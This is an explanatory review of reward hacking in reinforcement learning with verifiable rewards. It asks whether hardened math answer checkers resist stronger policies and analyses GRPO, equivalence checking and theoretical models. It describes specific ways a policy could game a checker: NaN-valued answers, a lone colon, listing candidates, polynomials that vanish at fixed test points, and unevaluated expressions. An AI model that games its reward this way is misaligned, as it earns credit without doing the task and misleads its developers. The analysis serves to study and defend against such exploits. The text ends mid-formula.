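# Whether hardened mathematical answer verifiers stay robust against stronger policies

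## How math answers are rewarded, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program compares the final answer with one stored in the dataset, and a match earns a reward. Training then makes similar solutions more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and the method's popularity to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

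Checking programs occasionally reward wrong answers. Because training reinforces whatever is rewarded, even a small parser bug can teach a model to keep giving the wrong answers it lets through. Developers respond by hardening the checker, which means changing its rules or the data so that known wrong answers are no longer rewarded. It is an open question whether this is enough. A hardened checker may have no errors left worth exploiting, or the remaining errors may take longer to find but still turn up as training runs get longer and models become more capable.

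### One problem through the loop

One example problem is to find the probability that four points chosen at random on a circle all lie on some semicircle. The dataset stores 1/2 as the reference answer, the answer that counts as correct.

The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It receives the problem with an instruction to put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. It produces eight responses, or rollouts, which differ because each token (a word or piece of a word) is sampled at random according to the policy's probabilities. Suppose one rollout ends with 1/2 in the box, three with 1/8, two with 1/4 and one with 3/8. The eighth reaches the length limit before it boxes an answer.

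A rule-based answer checker now processes each rollout in three stages. Extraction finds the final answer, usually the contents of the last box; the unfinished rollout drops out here. Normalisation puts the answer into a standard form by stripping spaces and dollar signs and converting LaTeX fractions to plain text such as 1/2. The equivalence check then decides whether the result denotes the same mathematical object as the reference answer. No program can do this for every pair of expressions, and checkers differ a good deal in how much they attempt. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three popular checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The one in the Verl training library mostly matches strings. The Qwen-Math verifier and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also process the LaTeX, so they can recognise equal expressions that are written differently.

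The rollout with 1/2 in the box gets a reward of 1, and the other seven get 0. Nothing above the box affects the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a second reward of equal weight for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags, but they too put no constraint on the reasoning itself.

The rewards now have to change the model. DeepSeek's algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the others in its group. The score is the advantage:

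A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

With one reward in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The rewarded rollout gets 0.875 / 0.331, about 2.65. Each of the other seven gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives 2.47 and −0.35. The published formula does not specify which.)

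For k rewarded rollouts in a group of G, the arithmetic reduces to √((G − k)/k) for the rewarded ones and −√(k/(G − k)) for the rest:

| Rewarded, out of 8 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the rewards have no spread and the problem contributes nothing to that update. A success gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group succeed. DeepSeek sampled sixteen rollouts per question, so a lone success has an advantage of √15, about 3.87.

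The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping limits how much the objective can reward a large change in probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The same advantage applies to the whole rollout, so the update reinforces or discourages useful steps, detours and any odd phrase before the boxed answer together.

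The checker's output is the only information about correctness in this calculation. If the single reward had gone to one of the rollouts with 1/8, that rollout would have received the same 2.65. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### Two kinds of error, and a second judge

A false negative is a correct answer that fails to earn the reward. A common example is a checker that only matches strings and so rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. Huang and colleagues add the examples of 0.5π against 90° in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". If one of the seven unrewarded rollouts on the circle problem had boxed 0.5, it would have received −0.38, the same as a rollout with the wrong answer 1/8, and training would have discouraged a correct solution because of its notation.

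A false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward. Gupta and Joshi report one from an audit of a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. If the reference was 20,000, an answer of 20,001 would pass. Hardening this checker would mean adding a rule, for instance that two whole numbers match only if they are identical, which would reject 20,001.

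This false positive does limited damage, because a policy whose answer is within one of 20,000 has usually solved most of the problem. Training would leave its counting slips uncorrected but would not teach it to stop counting. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi recount that some model-based verifiers, which are language models that judge whether an answer matches the reference, will approve a response that consists of a single colon. The property of a response that makes the checker err is called the trigger. Here the trigger is the colon, which any policy can easily produce on any problem. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Much of the dispute about hardened checkers is over whether their remaining false positives are more like the off-by-one answer or more like the colon.

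To find out during a run, researchers need a judge that the policy is not training against. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. At each saved checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, generated responses and had GPT-4o score them to get what is called the oracle reward. Suppose the checker rewards 620 of the 1,000 responses and GPT-4o accepts 630, so the two totals nearly match. If the checker rewards 800 at a later checkpoint and GPT-4o accepts 500, then GPT-4o has rejected at least 300 of the rewarded responses.

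Calling GPT-4o an "oracle" overstates its reliability. It agreed well with human annotators on 1,000 sample judgments (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those samples did not come from a policy optimised for weeks against a checker. A second judge that uses the same reference answer as the checker will also repeat any mistake in that reference.

### What "stronger" can mean

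Claims about whether a checker will hold up against stronger policies often conflate different meanings of "stronger". A policy may be stronger because it starts with more capability, for example as a 32-billion-parameter model where earlier runs used 7 billion. That changes which responses it can produce. Huang and colleagues suspected this kind of effect when the policies they trained didn't exploit one of their model-based verifiers, even though simple attacks often fooled it. They guessed that the policies were too weak to exploit its flaws.

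More training also makes a policy stronger, and it gives rare quirks more chances to appear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. A quirk with a one-in-a-million chance per response would be expected to appear about five times. Each time, if the response with the quirk were the only one rewarded in its group, it would get the group's largest advantage.

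A policy can also become stronger by using more computation per answer. A model that may write 65,000 tokens has more room to solve the problem, and also more room to try out formats and candidate answers before committing to one. Real runs combine longer answers with more training steps. At step 8,200 of the R1-Zero run, Guo and colleagues doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped. If a checker exploit had appeared just after that, nobody could have told from the curve alone whether the extra steps or the extra length had produced it.

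### The case for trusting rules

Confidence in rule-based rewards grew out of bad experience with learned reward models. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for their reasoning tasks because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that a policy can earn reward without doing the task. They added that such models need retraining, which takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. They did use a learned reward for general helpfulness in a later stage of R1, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps might lead to hacking. For mathematics, they considered rules that check a boxed answer reliable enough to use throughout training.

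Their results give this some support. Over the R1-Zero run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That rise would have been very unlikely if the checker's false positives had dominated training. It doesn't rule out a low rate of false positives, since a policy can improve on competition problems while also collecting some unearned reward on its training set.

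DeepSeek claimed only that a reward from a model is more open to exploitation than a reward from rules. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced PRIME, a method that adds a learned reward for each token to the reward for the final answer. They wrote that optimising against a static reward model "eventually leads to overoptimization or reward hacking", so they kept updating theirs during the run. The labels for those updates came from the program that checks the final answer, which they treated as ground truth. According to Gupta and Joshi, the PRIME paper went further than DeepSeek and called exact match unhackable. If so, its argument that a fixed reward eventually fails applies to learned rewards but not to the fixed program that supplies their labels.

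The boldest wording is in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), which describes RLVR as anchoring the policy to "deterministic programmatic oracles to eliminate reward hacking". Gupta and Joshi summarise the reasoning as the idea that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Elsewhere, Srivastava and Aggarwal are more cautious, acknowledging that a reward on the final answer treats a lucky guess as equal to a rigorous proof, and that a program can pass a finite set of tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. A deterministic check can therefore perform its comparison flawlessly and still reward something other than a solution.

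### The case that a fixed checker is only a proxy

The opposing view is that "a verifier is not an oracle", as Gupta and Joshi put it, and that training will find any difference between the two. Their October 2026 paper synthesises 58 studies, published up to the previous month, that measure, analyse or try to reduce errors in automatic rewards. It covers unit tests for code and rubric-based judging as well as mathematics.

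Their main conclusion is that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, although on a fixed training budget they can also lower the final accuracy. A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or ruin the run, sometimes even if it is very rare at first. Gupta and Joshi write that "accuracy measured before training says little about robustness during it", so a checker with an excellent score on a fixed set of answers may still be unsafe to train against.

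Gupta and Joshi are less sure about the checkers at issue here than that sentence suggests. For checkers that compare with a reference answer, they describe the idea that errors shift as the policy improves as a hypothesis. Its main support comes from a verifier that had no reference answer and that nobody was training against. They also consider it sound to choose rule-based rewards for their resistance to hacking, since answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during a training run, each on one task or a few models. When Gupta and Joshi write about hardening, they mean judges and test environments, so the claim that a hardened answer checker will eventually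 fail goes further than their argument.

Both camps expect a fixed learned reward to fail under long optimisation, but they disagree about rule-based checkers. One side thinks the remaining false positives are too few and too hard to reach, while the other thinks a good enough policy will reach them given enough samples.

### What each side should expect to see

The disagreement has a measurable consequence in the gap between training reward and oracle reward. If the oracle is right, the gap equals the share of all responses that are wrong but rewarded, minus the share that are correct but not rewarded.

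On the first view, hardening leaves only a tiny share of answers that are wrong but rewarded, and that share does not grow as the policy gets more problems right. The share that are correct but rejected may well grow, because Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers miss more correct answers when the answers come from stronger models. The gap, measured as training reward minus the policy's real accuracy, should therefore stay near zero or become negative, even after another ten thousand steps.

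Under the second view, the curve should look the same at first, until the policy happens on a trigger. Reinforcement then makes the trigger common, and the training reward keeps rising while the oracle reward stalls or falls. A patch closes this gap, but it later reopens when the policy finds a different trigger. The gap should appear sooner if the policy starts out more capable or gets more computation per answer.

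The second view has no deadline, so a flat gap over a few hundred steps is only weak evidence against it, but one sustained widening under a hardened rule-based checker would be strong evidence against the first. If 3% of responses are wrong but rewarded and another 3% are correct but rejected, the gap is zero even though the exploit is already present, so a careful study counts the two kinds of error separately. The most informative run would continue for a long time after a repair and test the same checker against policies of different strength.

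## What an equivalence checker cannot decide

A 1968 theorem implies that no equivalence checker can work for every pair of expressions. Even a strong policy will not necessarily profit from this limit, because the theorem concerns expressions that seldom occur as answers in training data, and a careful checker's unavoidable mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Checkers accept wrong answers for more ordinary reasons, such as rounding.

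### Richardson's theorem

Daniel Richardson proved that two questions about a certain class of functions are undecidable, which means that no program can answer either one correctly for every function in the class. The questions are whether the function equals zero at some real x and whether it is positive at some real x. *Schanuel’s conjecture and the roots of elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2025) defines the class as every function that can be built from the constants 1, log 2 and π and the functions x, sin x and eˣ by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition (putting one function inside another).

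The proof turns a question about whole numbers into a question about real functions. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had already found an equation, built from polynomials and powers of 2, for which no program can decide which values of one parameter allow a solution in positive integers. Richardson's class can express this equation because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, and 2ˣ equals e to the power x log 2. The proof also combines the several unknowns into one variable. A program that found roots for the whole class could then decide which parameter values allow a solution, which is impossible.

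A checker comparing two functions A and B has to answer a slightly different question, whether A − B is zero everywhere. This is undecidable once the class of functions also includes the absolute value, and MathWorld, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics, presents the theorem in this form. The function f + |f| equals 2f where f is positive and 0 elsewhere, so it is zero everywhere exactly when f is never positive. A program that could recognise every zero function could therefore decide whether f has a positive value, which Richardson had shown to be impossible. An answer can also involve an absolute value without showing one explicitly, because √(x²) is |x|.

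Later proofs of the results about roots and positive values needed fewer constants and functions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. That made log 2 and eˣ unnecessary, and P. S. Wang, building on work by Richardson and B. F. Caviness, proved the same undecidability using only 1, π, x and sin x. In *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, Laczkovich then eliminated π and most of the composition of functions, using only sums and products of 1, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x sin xⁿ) for positive integers n.

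Even for small functions of this kind, whether a root exists can depend on number theory. Laczkovich gives the example 2 + cos x + cos x². At a root, both cosines would equal −1, so x and x² would both be odd multiples of π. Together, these conditions would make π a ratio of whole numbers. Because π is irrational, the function has no root, but plotting it could not prove this.

Undecidability is a property of the whole infinite class, though. It is often easy to prove that a particular pair of expressions is equal or unequal, and a program may correctly decide every pair that comes up in a training run.

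### Where the theorem does not reach

A program can check whether two rational numbers a/b and c/d are equal by testing whether ad = bc. For polynomials with rational coefficients, it can multiply out the brackets and compare coefficients. Equality is also decidable for algebraic numbers, which are the roots of such polynomials. For instance, √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6) are equal because both are positive and both have the square 5 + 2√6. In general, a program can calculate a minimum distance between two given algebraic numbers if they differ, then compute enough digits to check whether they are closer than that and therefore equal.

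Some trigonometric functions have an equally simple test. Laczkovich proves that every function built from rational numbers, x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ by addition and multiplication has exactly one form in which no cosine is squared or raised to a higher power. A program can reach this form by replacing each cos² with 1 − sin² and multiplying out. This turns cos⁴x − sin⁴x into 1 − 2 sin²x, so a checker could match those two answers with certainty. Deciding whether such a function has a root is much harder, but a checker that only compares answers doesn't have to do that.

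Richardson's theorem needs a variable, so it does not cover constants built with exponentials and logarithms, and his 1968 paper left that case open. According to a passage quoted in a Physics Forums thread, *Testing if real-valued expressions are negative*, he knew of no method for deciding whether an expression without variables is negative. He later found a procedure for recognising zero among a broad class of constants, and proved in *How to recognize zero?* (1997) that it always finishes unless the input contains a counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture.

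Schanuel's conjecture is that if n complex numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then among these numbers and their exponentials there are at least n that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. Roughly, exponentials have no accidental algebraic relations. The conjecture would imply that no such equation connects e and π, which nobody has proved.

Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* how a zero test of this kind works. Two searches run side by side. One computes the constant to more and more digits and stops when error bounds show that it cannot be zero. The other looks for relations that allow it to remove exponentials and logarithms from the expression, and proves each relation before using it. In their example, √−1 − exp(log(−1)/2), the exponent is half of log(−1), so the exponential can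 be rewritten as √−1 and the difference is zero. If the conjecture is true, one of the searches always finishes. If it is false, both may run forever on some inputs, but the procedure still never returns a wrong verdict.

Equivalence is decidable for most answers in training data. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) describe the answers in existing post-training datasets as mostly multiple-choice options, numerical values and simple mathematical objects. Their own dataset deliberately differs, with 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Piecewise functions can express the absolute value, so datasets like this come closer to the expressions the theorem covers.

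The comparison can be hard even when the reference answer is simple, because the policy chooses the expression in the boxed answer. If the reference is 1/2, the policy could write an infinite series or an integral that no existing method can evaluate. A checker can deal with this by accepting only kinds of expressions whose equivalence it can decide, but it will then reject some correct answers in unusual notation.

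### How checkers compare expressions in practice

The checkers used in training rarely run a complete decision procedure, even where one exists. Many rely on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and combine several faster methods.

The method that takes the least computation is to compare canonical forms. A canonical form is a standard way of writing an object that is the same for every equal version of it. For fractions, this is lowest terms with a positive denominator. For polynomials, it is the expanded form with terms in a fixed order. Two answers are equal exactly when their canonical forms are identical.

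When no canonical form is available, a checker can subtract one answer from the other and use SymPy to simplify the difference. SymPy's simplifier is a heuristic that tries many rewriting rules, such as cancelling factors or applying trigonometric identities, and keeps a short result. A result of 0 shows that the answers are equal if the rules used were valid for the values in question. Any other result may only mean that the simplifier missed the right sequence of steps.

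Numerical evaluation avoids the search for a sequence of steps. The program computes both answers as decimals and accepts them if they agree within a tolerance. For functions, it first substitutes numbers for the variables. This is fast and works with nearly any notation the program can parse, but a match is only evidence of equality.

Symbolic simplification can also take minutes or run out of memory on a short input. Since one training step may involve hundreds or thousands of answers, developers set a time limit. When it expires, their code may reject the answer or pass it to a more lenient test.

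### Choosing the test points

Evaluation at points can be very reliable for polynomials. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma covers a polynomial that is not identically zero and has total degree d. If a program draws a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S, the probability that the polynomial comes out as zero is at most

d / |S|

where |S| is the number of values in the set. In one variable, the reason is that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

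Suppose a wrong answer differs from the reference by a polynomial of degree 10, and the checker draws from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000. One draw accepts the wrong answer with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. Two independent draws reduce this to one in ten billion. Over 5.3 million wrong answers, about the number of responses in the R1-Zero run, one draw would accept at most 53 on average, and two draws about 0.0005. The policy would also learn little from the few that were accepted, since the same answer would almost certainly fail the next time.

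Fixed test points offer no such protection. Suppose the checker always uses x = 1, 2 and 3, and the reference is x² + 1. The policy can add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is zero at all three points, and box

x³ − 5x² + 11x − 5

The wrong answer and the reference both give 2, 5 and 10 at the test points, but at x = 4 the wrong answer gives 23 and the reference gives 17.

This trick works only if the policy can already produce the right polynomial, so the policy has little to gain from it. A formula guessed from small cases is more worrying. Suppose n points on a circle are all joined in pairs by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at one interior point. For n from 1 to 5, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. These values fit 2ⁿ⁻¹, but six points give 31 regions, not 32. A checker that tested only the first five values would reward the wrong formula, as well as similar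 guesses on other problems where the pattern fails only after the tested values.

Fresh random points close this gap because the program draws them after the policy has given its answer. The program must draw new points for each comparison, because a random generator restarted from the same seed produces the same points again. The lemma also needs a limit on the degree d. The product of (x − k) for all k from 1 to 1,000,000 takes only a few characters to write in LaTeX, but it has degree 1,000,000 and is zero at every number the checker in the example can draw. A cap on the degree or a much larger set of test values would prevent this.

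The lemma gives no guarantee for answers that aren't polynomials. For example, adding sin(πx) to a function doesn't change its values at whole numbers, a fact that Richardson's proof also uses. Testing at random decimals would expose the added term, but finite precision then becomes a problem.

A famous example is exp(π√163), which is approximately

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925

The number exp(π√163) is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ less than the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. Rounded to 29 significant digits, the two are identical, and a difference first appears at the thirtieth. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and neighbouring representable numbers of this size are 32 apart. If the reference answer were exp(π√163) and the policy boxed the whole number, a numerical check with a normal tolerance would accept it.

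The two numbers are different because exp(π√163) is transcendental and so cannot be a whole number. This follows from the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, since exp(π√163) can be written as −1 raised to the power −i√163. Computing more digits would distinguish these two numbers, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every pair.

A policy could hardly use this coincidence to gain unearned reward, though, because it involves only one peculiar constant. To land within a tiny distance of any other reference answer, the policy would have to know that answer's value. Tolerance errors become more serious as the tolerance gets wider, as in the checker that accepted answers above 10,000 that were off by one.

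### From undecidable to exploitable

Richardson's theorem does not by itself show that a checker can be exploited. A checker that always finishes must sometimes err if it has to handle every expression in the class, but its errors can all be false negatives. Suppose a checker accepts an answer only after finding a valid proof of equality, and rejects it if the time limit expires first. Its mathematics never produces a false positive, however capable the policy becomes, but it rejects correct answers whose proofs it fails to find.

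The undecidability lies on the same side, because only pairs of equal functions can keep a program searching forever for a difference. If two functions in Richardson's class differ anywhere, they also differ at some rational x, because they are continuous. A program that goes through the rational numbers one by one and computes both functions with strict error bounds will therefore eventually refute any wrong answer.

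In practice, a checker reaches its time limit long before undecidability matters, so the important choice is which verdict it returns when it can't reach a conclusion. If it treats "no difference found" as a match, a policy can gain reward by writing answers that are hard to analyse. Rejecting inconclusive answers removes that incentive.

Faulty error handling can let through far more wrong answers than any coincidence of digits. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, by a value called NaN, "not a number". Every ordering comparison with NaN is false. Suppose a checker rejects an answer when its distance from the reference is greater than 0.000001, and accepts it otherwise. If the policy's answer evaluates to NaN, the distance is also NaN, the "greater than" test is false, and the checker accepts the answer. This would work against any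 numerical reference, and a policy could produce such an answer as easily as the single colon that fooled some model-based verifiers. A one-line test for NaN before the comparison would fix the problem, and no theorem rules out such a fix.

Lenient fallbacks carry a similar risk. When SymPy cannot parse an answer, a checker may instead search the text for the reference answer. If the reference is 12, that rule would accept "12 or 15", and a policy could earn reward by listing candidates. A parser bug can have the same effect if it silently drops the part of an answer that made it wrong.

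Hard equivalence problems can still lead indirectly to false positives. A strict checker rejects some correct answers, and Huang and colleagues found that it rejects more of them as models get stronger. This gives developers a reason to widen tolerances or add fallbacks, which let wrong answers through. But the pressure to loosen the checker comes mainly from notation, and very little of it comes from undecidable problems.

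### Failures on easy equivalences

The examples that Aggarwal and colleagues give from their early experiments with SymPy-based checking bear this out. All three are correct answers that the checker refused:

| What the two answers contain | How they differ on the page |
|---|---|
| A probability density in u and v | Factors grouped differently; conditions on u and v introduced by the word "for" in one version |
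| The number −4ni | Order of n and i reversed; the i upright in one version and italic in the other |
| A generating function with an infinite product | Product index n in one version and m in the other; an introductory phrase before the formula |

Showing that the expressions in each of these pairs are equal takes no deep mathematics. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the order of terms, but SymPy already puts ordinary commuting factors into a fixed order. A likelier cause, at least for −4ni, is the translation from LaTeX, which can turn an upright i and an italic i into two unrelated symbols. Better parsing could fix that without a better method for deciding equality.

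The same team also found wrong acceptances. They generated answers to their benchmark problems with OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, then compared Math-Verify's verdicts with those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They sampled 200 disagreements, 100 where only Math-Verify accepted the answer and 100 where only o3 did. Two human annotators judged each case, and the team kept the 168 on which both agreed. Of these, 75 answers were equivalent to the reference and 93 were not.

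The o3 verdict was right in 158 of the 168 cases (94.05%). Since the two checkers disagreed in every case, Math-Verify was right in the other 10. Even if all 10 were among the 93 wrong answers, Math-Verify still accepted the other 83. Its error rate can't be estimated from these cases, because the team chose only disagreements and deliberately balanced the two kinds. But they show that a widely used rule-based checker accepts wrong answers from models that nobody had trained to fool it, at least when the answers are complicated objects. They don't show whether a policy could learn to produce such answers at will.

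### Accepting if either checker accepts

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a checker designed to avoid unnecessary refusals. The team used it in training a 32-billion-parameter model, mainly for programming. The training data included 278,000 mathematics problems, restricted to questions with definite answers that are easy to verify. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained exactly one marker closing the reasoning, exactly one boxed answer, and an answer that the checker matched to the reference. Otherwise it earned −1. The single-box rule prevents a policy from earning the reward by boxing several candidate answers.

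The team note that mathematical expressions have no general normal form, so they rely on heuristics. Their program builds one set of equivalent expressions from the policy's answer and another from the reference. It expands the sets by replacing strings, converting Unicode symbols to LaTeX, standardising the LaTeX, computing decimals to a certain precision, and simplifying with SymPy. It handles matrices and intervals the same way, entry by entry. The program accepts the answer if the two sets share a member. For example, a reference of 1/2 can yield 0.5, which matches an answer of 0.5.

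This design finds matches that need several conversions in a row, but one bad conversion, most obviously rounding, can connect two unequal answers. If a conversion to decimals kept fewer than 30 significant digits, exp(π√163) and the nearest whole number could round to the same value, and their sets would overlap.

*CWM* then combines this program with Math-Verify and counts an answer as correct if either accepts it. The combination rejects a correct answer only when both programs do. If two checkers reject 6% and 4% of correct answers, the pair rejects at most 4%, and only 0.24% if their errors are independent. But the pair also accepts every wrong answer that either checker accepts. If the two accept 0.5% and 0.8% of wrong answers, the pair accepts between 0.8% and 1.3%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

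A policy can get unearned reward from any answer that fools either program. This also makes hardening more difficult, because removing a false positive from the custom program has no effect if Math-Verify still accepts the same answer. Requiring both programs to accept would let fewer wrong answers through but refuse more correct ones. The 4% and 6% refusal rates would combine to between 6% and 10%, which could discourage a good deal of correct work.

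### Equivalent answers that solve nothing

Even a perfect equivalence checker would allow some unearned rewards. A policy asked to compute 37 × 43 could put "37 × 43" in the answer box, and the checker would accept it because it equals the reference answer, 1591. This isn't strictly a false positive, since the answer isn't wrong, but the policy gets the reward without doing the multiplication.

Better equivalence checking makes it easier for a policy to get credit for an answer it hasn't worked out. A program that only matches strings rejects "37 × 43", while one that uses SymPy can compute the product and accept it. The same applies to an integral that the policy copies from the question into the box, or to "2¹⁰⁰ mod 7" as the answer to a question about a remainder. The published description of the CWM checker lists conversions for establishing equality but doesn't mention a requirement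 that the answer be worked out, so an unevaluated product would presumably pass.

How much this matters depends on the problems. A dataset of arithmetic or routine calculus exercises would be very vulnerable, because a policy could copy the expression in the question and let the checker evaluate it. The problem of the four points on a circle has no such expression to copy. Many word problems fall in between. Asked for the sum of the multiples of 7 up to 100, a policy could box the sum of 7k for k from 1 to 14 and leave the checker to compute 735. The policy would have turned the question into the right calculation and skipped only the last step, but repeated rewards for such answers could still teach it to stop early.

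The existence of this opening doesn't show that any trained policy has used it. A developer could look for such use by counting how often boxed answers contain unevaluated operations when the reference is a plain number, and checking whether that share rises during training.

To reject unfinished answers, a checker needs a rule about the form of the answer as well as its value. If the reference is a whole number, for instance, the checker could accept only digits. This rule is easy to program because it only inspects how the answer is written. But it would also reject the binomial coefficient "20 choose 10" when the reference is 184,756, although many teachers would accept the coefficient as a finished answer to a counting problem. A developer can make such rejections less common by stating the required form in the prompt.

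## How training amplifies an accepted error: the theory

Whether training amplifies an accepted error depends largely on whether the policy can learn what triggers it. A checker that errs purely at random is the easiest case to analyse, because the policy has no trigger to learn.

### Random errors and the index J

Suppose a checker rejects one correct answer in ten and accepts one wrong answer in 200, and only chance decides which ones. A correct rollout earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.005. Training works on the difference, 0.895. In general, this difference is

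J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Statisticians call it Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers earn the reward more often than correct ones. Subtracting the group's average cancels whatever reward correct and wrong answers earn alike, so, as Gupta and Joshi explain, random errors scale GRPO's learning signal by J. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

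Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole run. They treat the policy's behaviour on one problem as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, some good and some bad. With one of each, the probability b of the bad one changes at the rate

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, b falls towards 0 and the policy learns. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero b rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise changes how long learning takes but not where it ends. In their model, a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy stops b somewhere between 0 and 1.

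They tested this on about 10,000 Python problems by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
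| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one, so the claim about "fate" still depends on the model.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3, possibly because they slowed early learning more. If the policy solved every problem 12.8% of the time, the checker with only false positives would reward 74% of responses, giving σ ≈ 0.44. The checker with only false negatives would reward under 4%, giving σ ≈ 0.19. Since the equation divides by σ, learning would start more than twice as fast with only false negatives.

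These results are encouraging for a hardened mathematics checker, whose J should be far above zero. Verifier errors can be fairly harmless in practice too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training against unit tests that accept some buggy programs. The share of false positives did not grow in any of three model families. However, it clearly declined in only one, while Rad and colleagues' model predicts that it should disappear. Another problem was not visible in the averages: close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain predictable tasks.

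### A good average with a bad exception

J averages over all wrong answers. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers, accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain trigger, and rejects all other wrong answers. If one wrong answer in 100,000 contains the trigger, J is 0.89999. According to the model, the policy should learn almost as well as with a perfect checker.

But a response with the trigger always earns 1, while a correct response earns 0.9 on average. J is 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1 when calculated only for wrong answers that contain the trigger. Rad and colleagues' policy collapsed at that value.

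The model does not capture this because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of a reward. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, but they kept them fixed in their experiments. When the rates change, the equation gives only the direction at each moment. As a policy learns a trigger and uses it in more of its wrong answers, the false positive rate rises, while the checker's score on a fixed set of answers stays the same.

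### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) drops the assumption that errors are random. In its model, every possible response to a problem belongs permanently to one of three groups: correct, hacked (wrong but accepted) or rejected. Let c be the probability that the policy gives a correct response and h the probability that it gives a hacked one. The checker accepts a share a = c + h of the policy's responses. Training maximises a, regardless of how a divides between c and h. The hacked share q = h/a is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, so c = a(1 − q).

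Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has improved, but the policy now gives correct answers 49% of the time instead of 54%. At any given moment, reward rises while correctness falls if

a · dq/dt > (1 − q) · da/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more responses. Starting from 60% acceptance and a 10% hacked share, correctness falls only if q rises by more than 1.5 percentage points for every point that acceptance rises. A policy can therefore hack more and still get better at mathematics for a while.

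To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues compare how changes in the model's weights affect each group. Let v be the direction of weight change that increases the logarithm of a group's probability fastest, with subscripts C, H and R for correct, hacked and rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when

(v_H − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + q‖v_H − v_C‖² > 0

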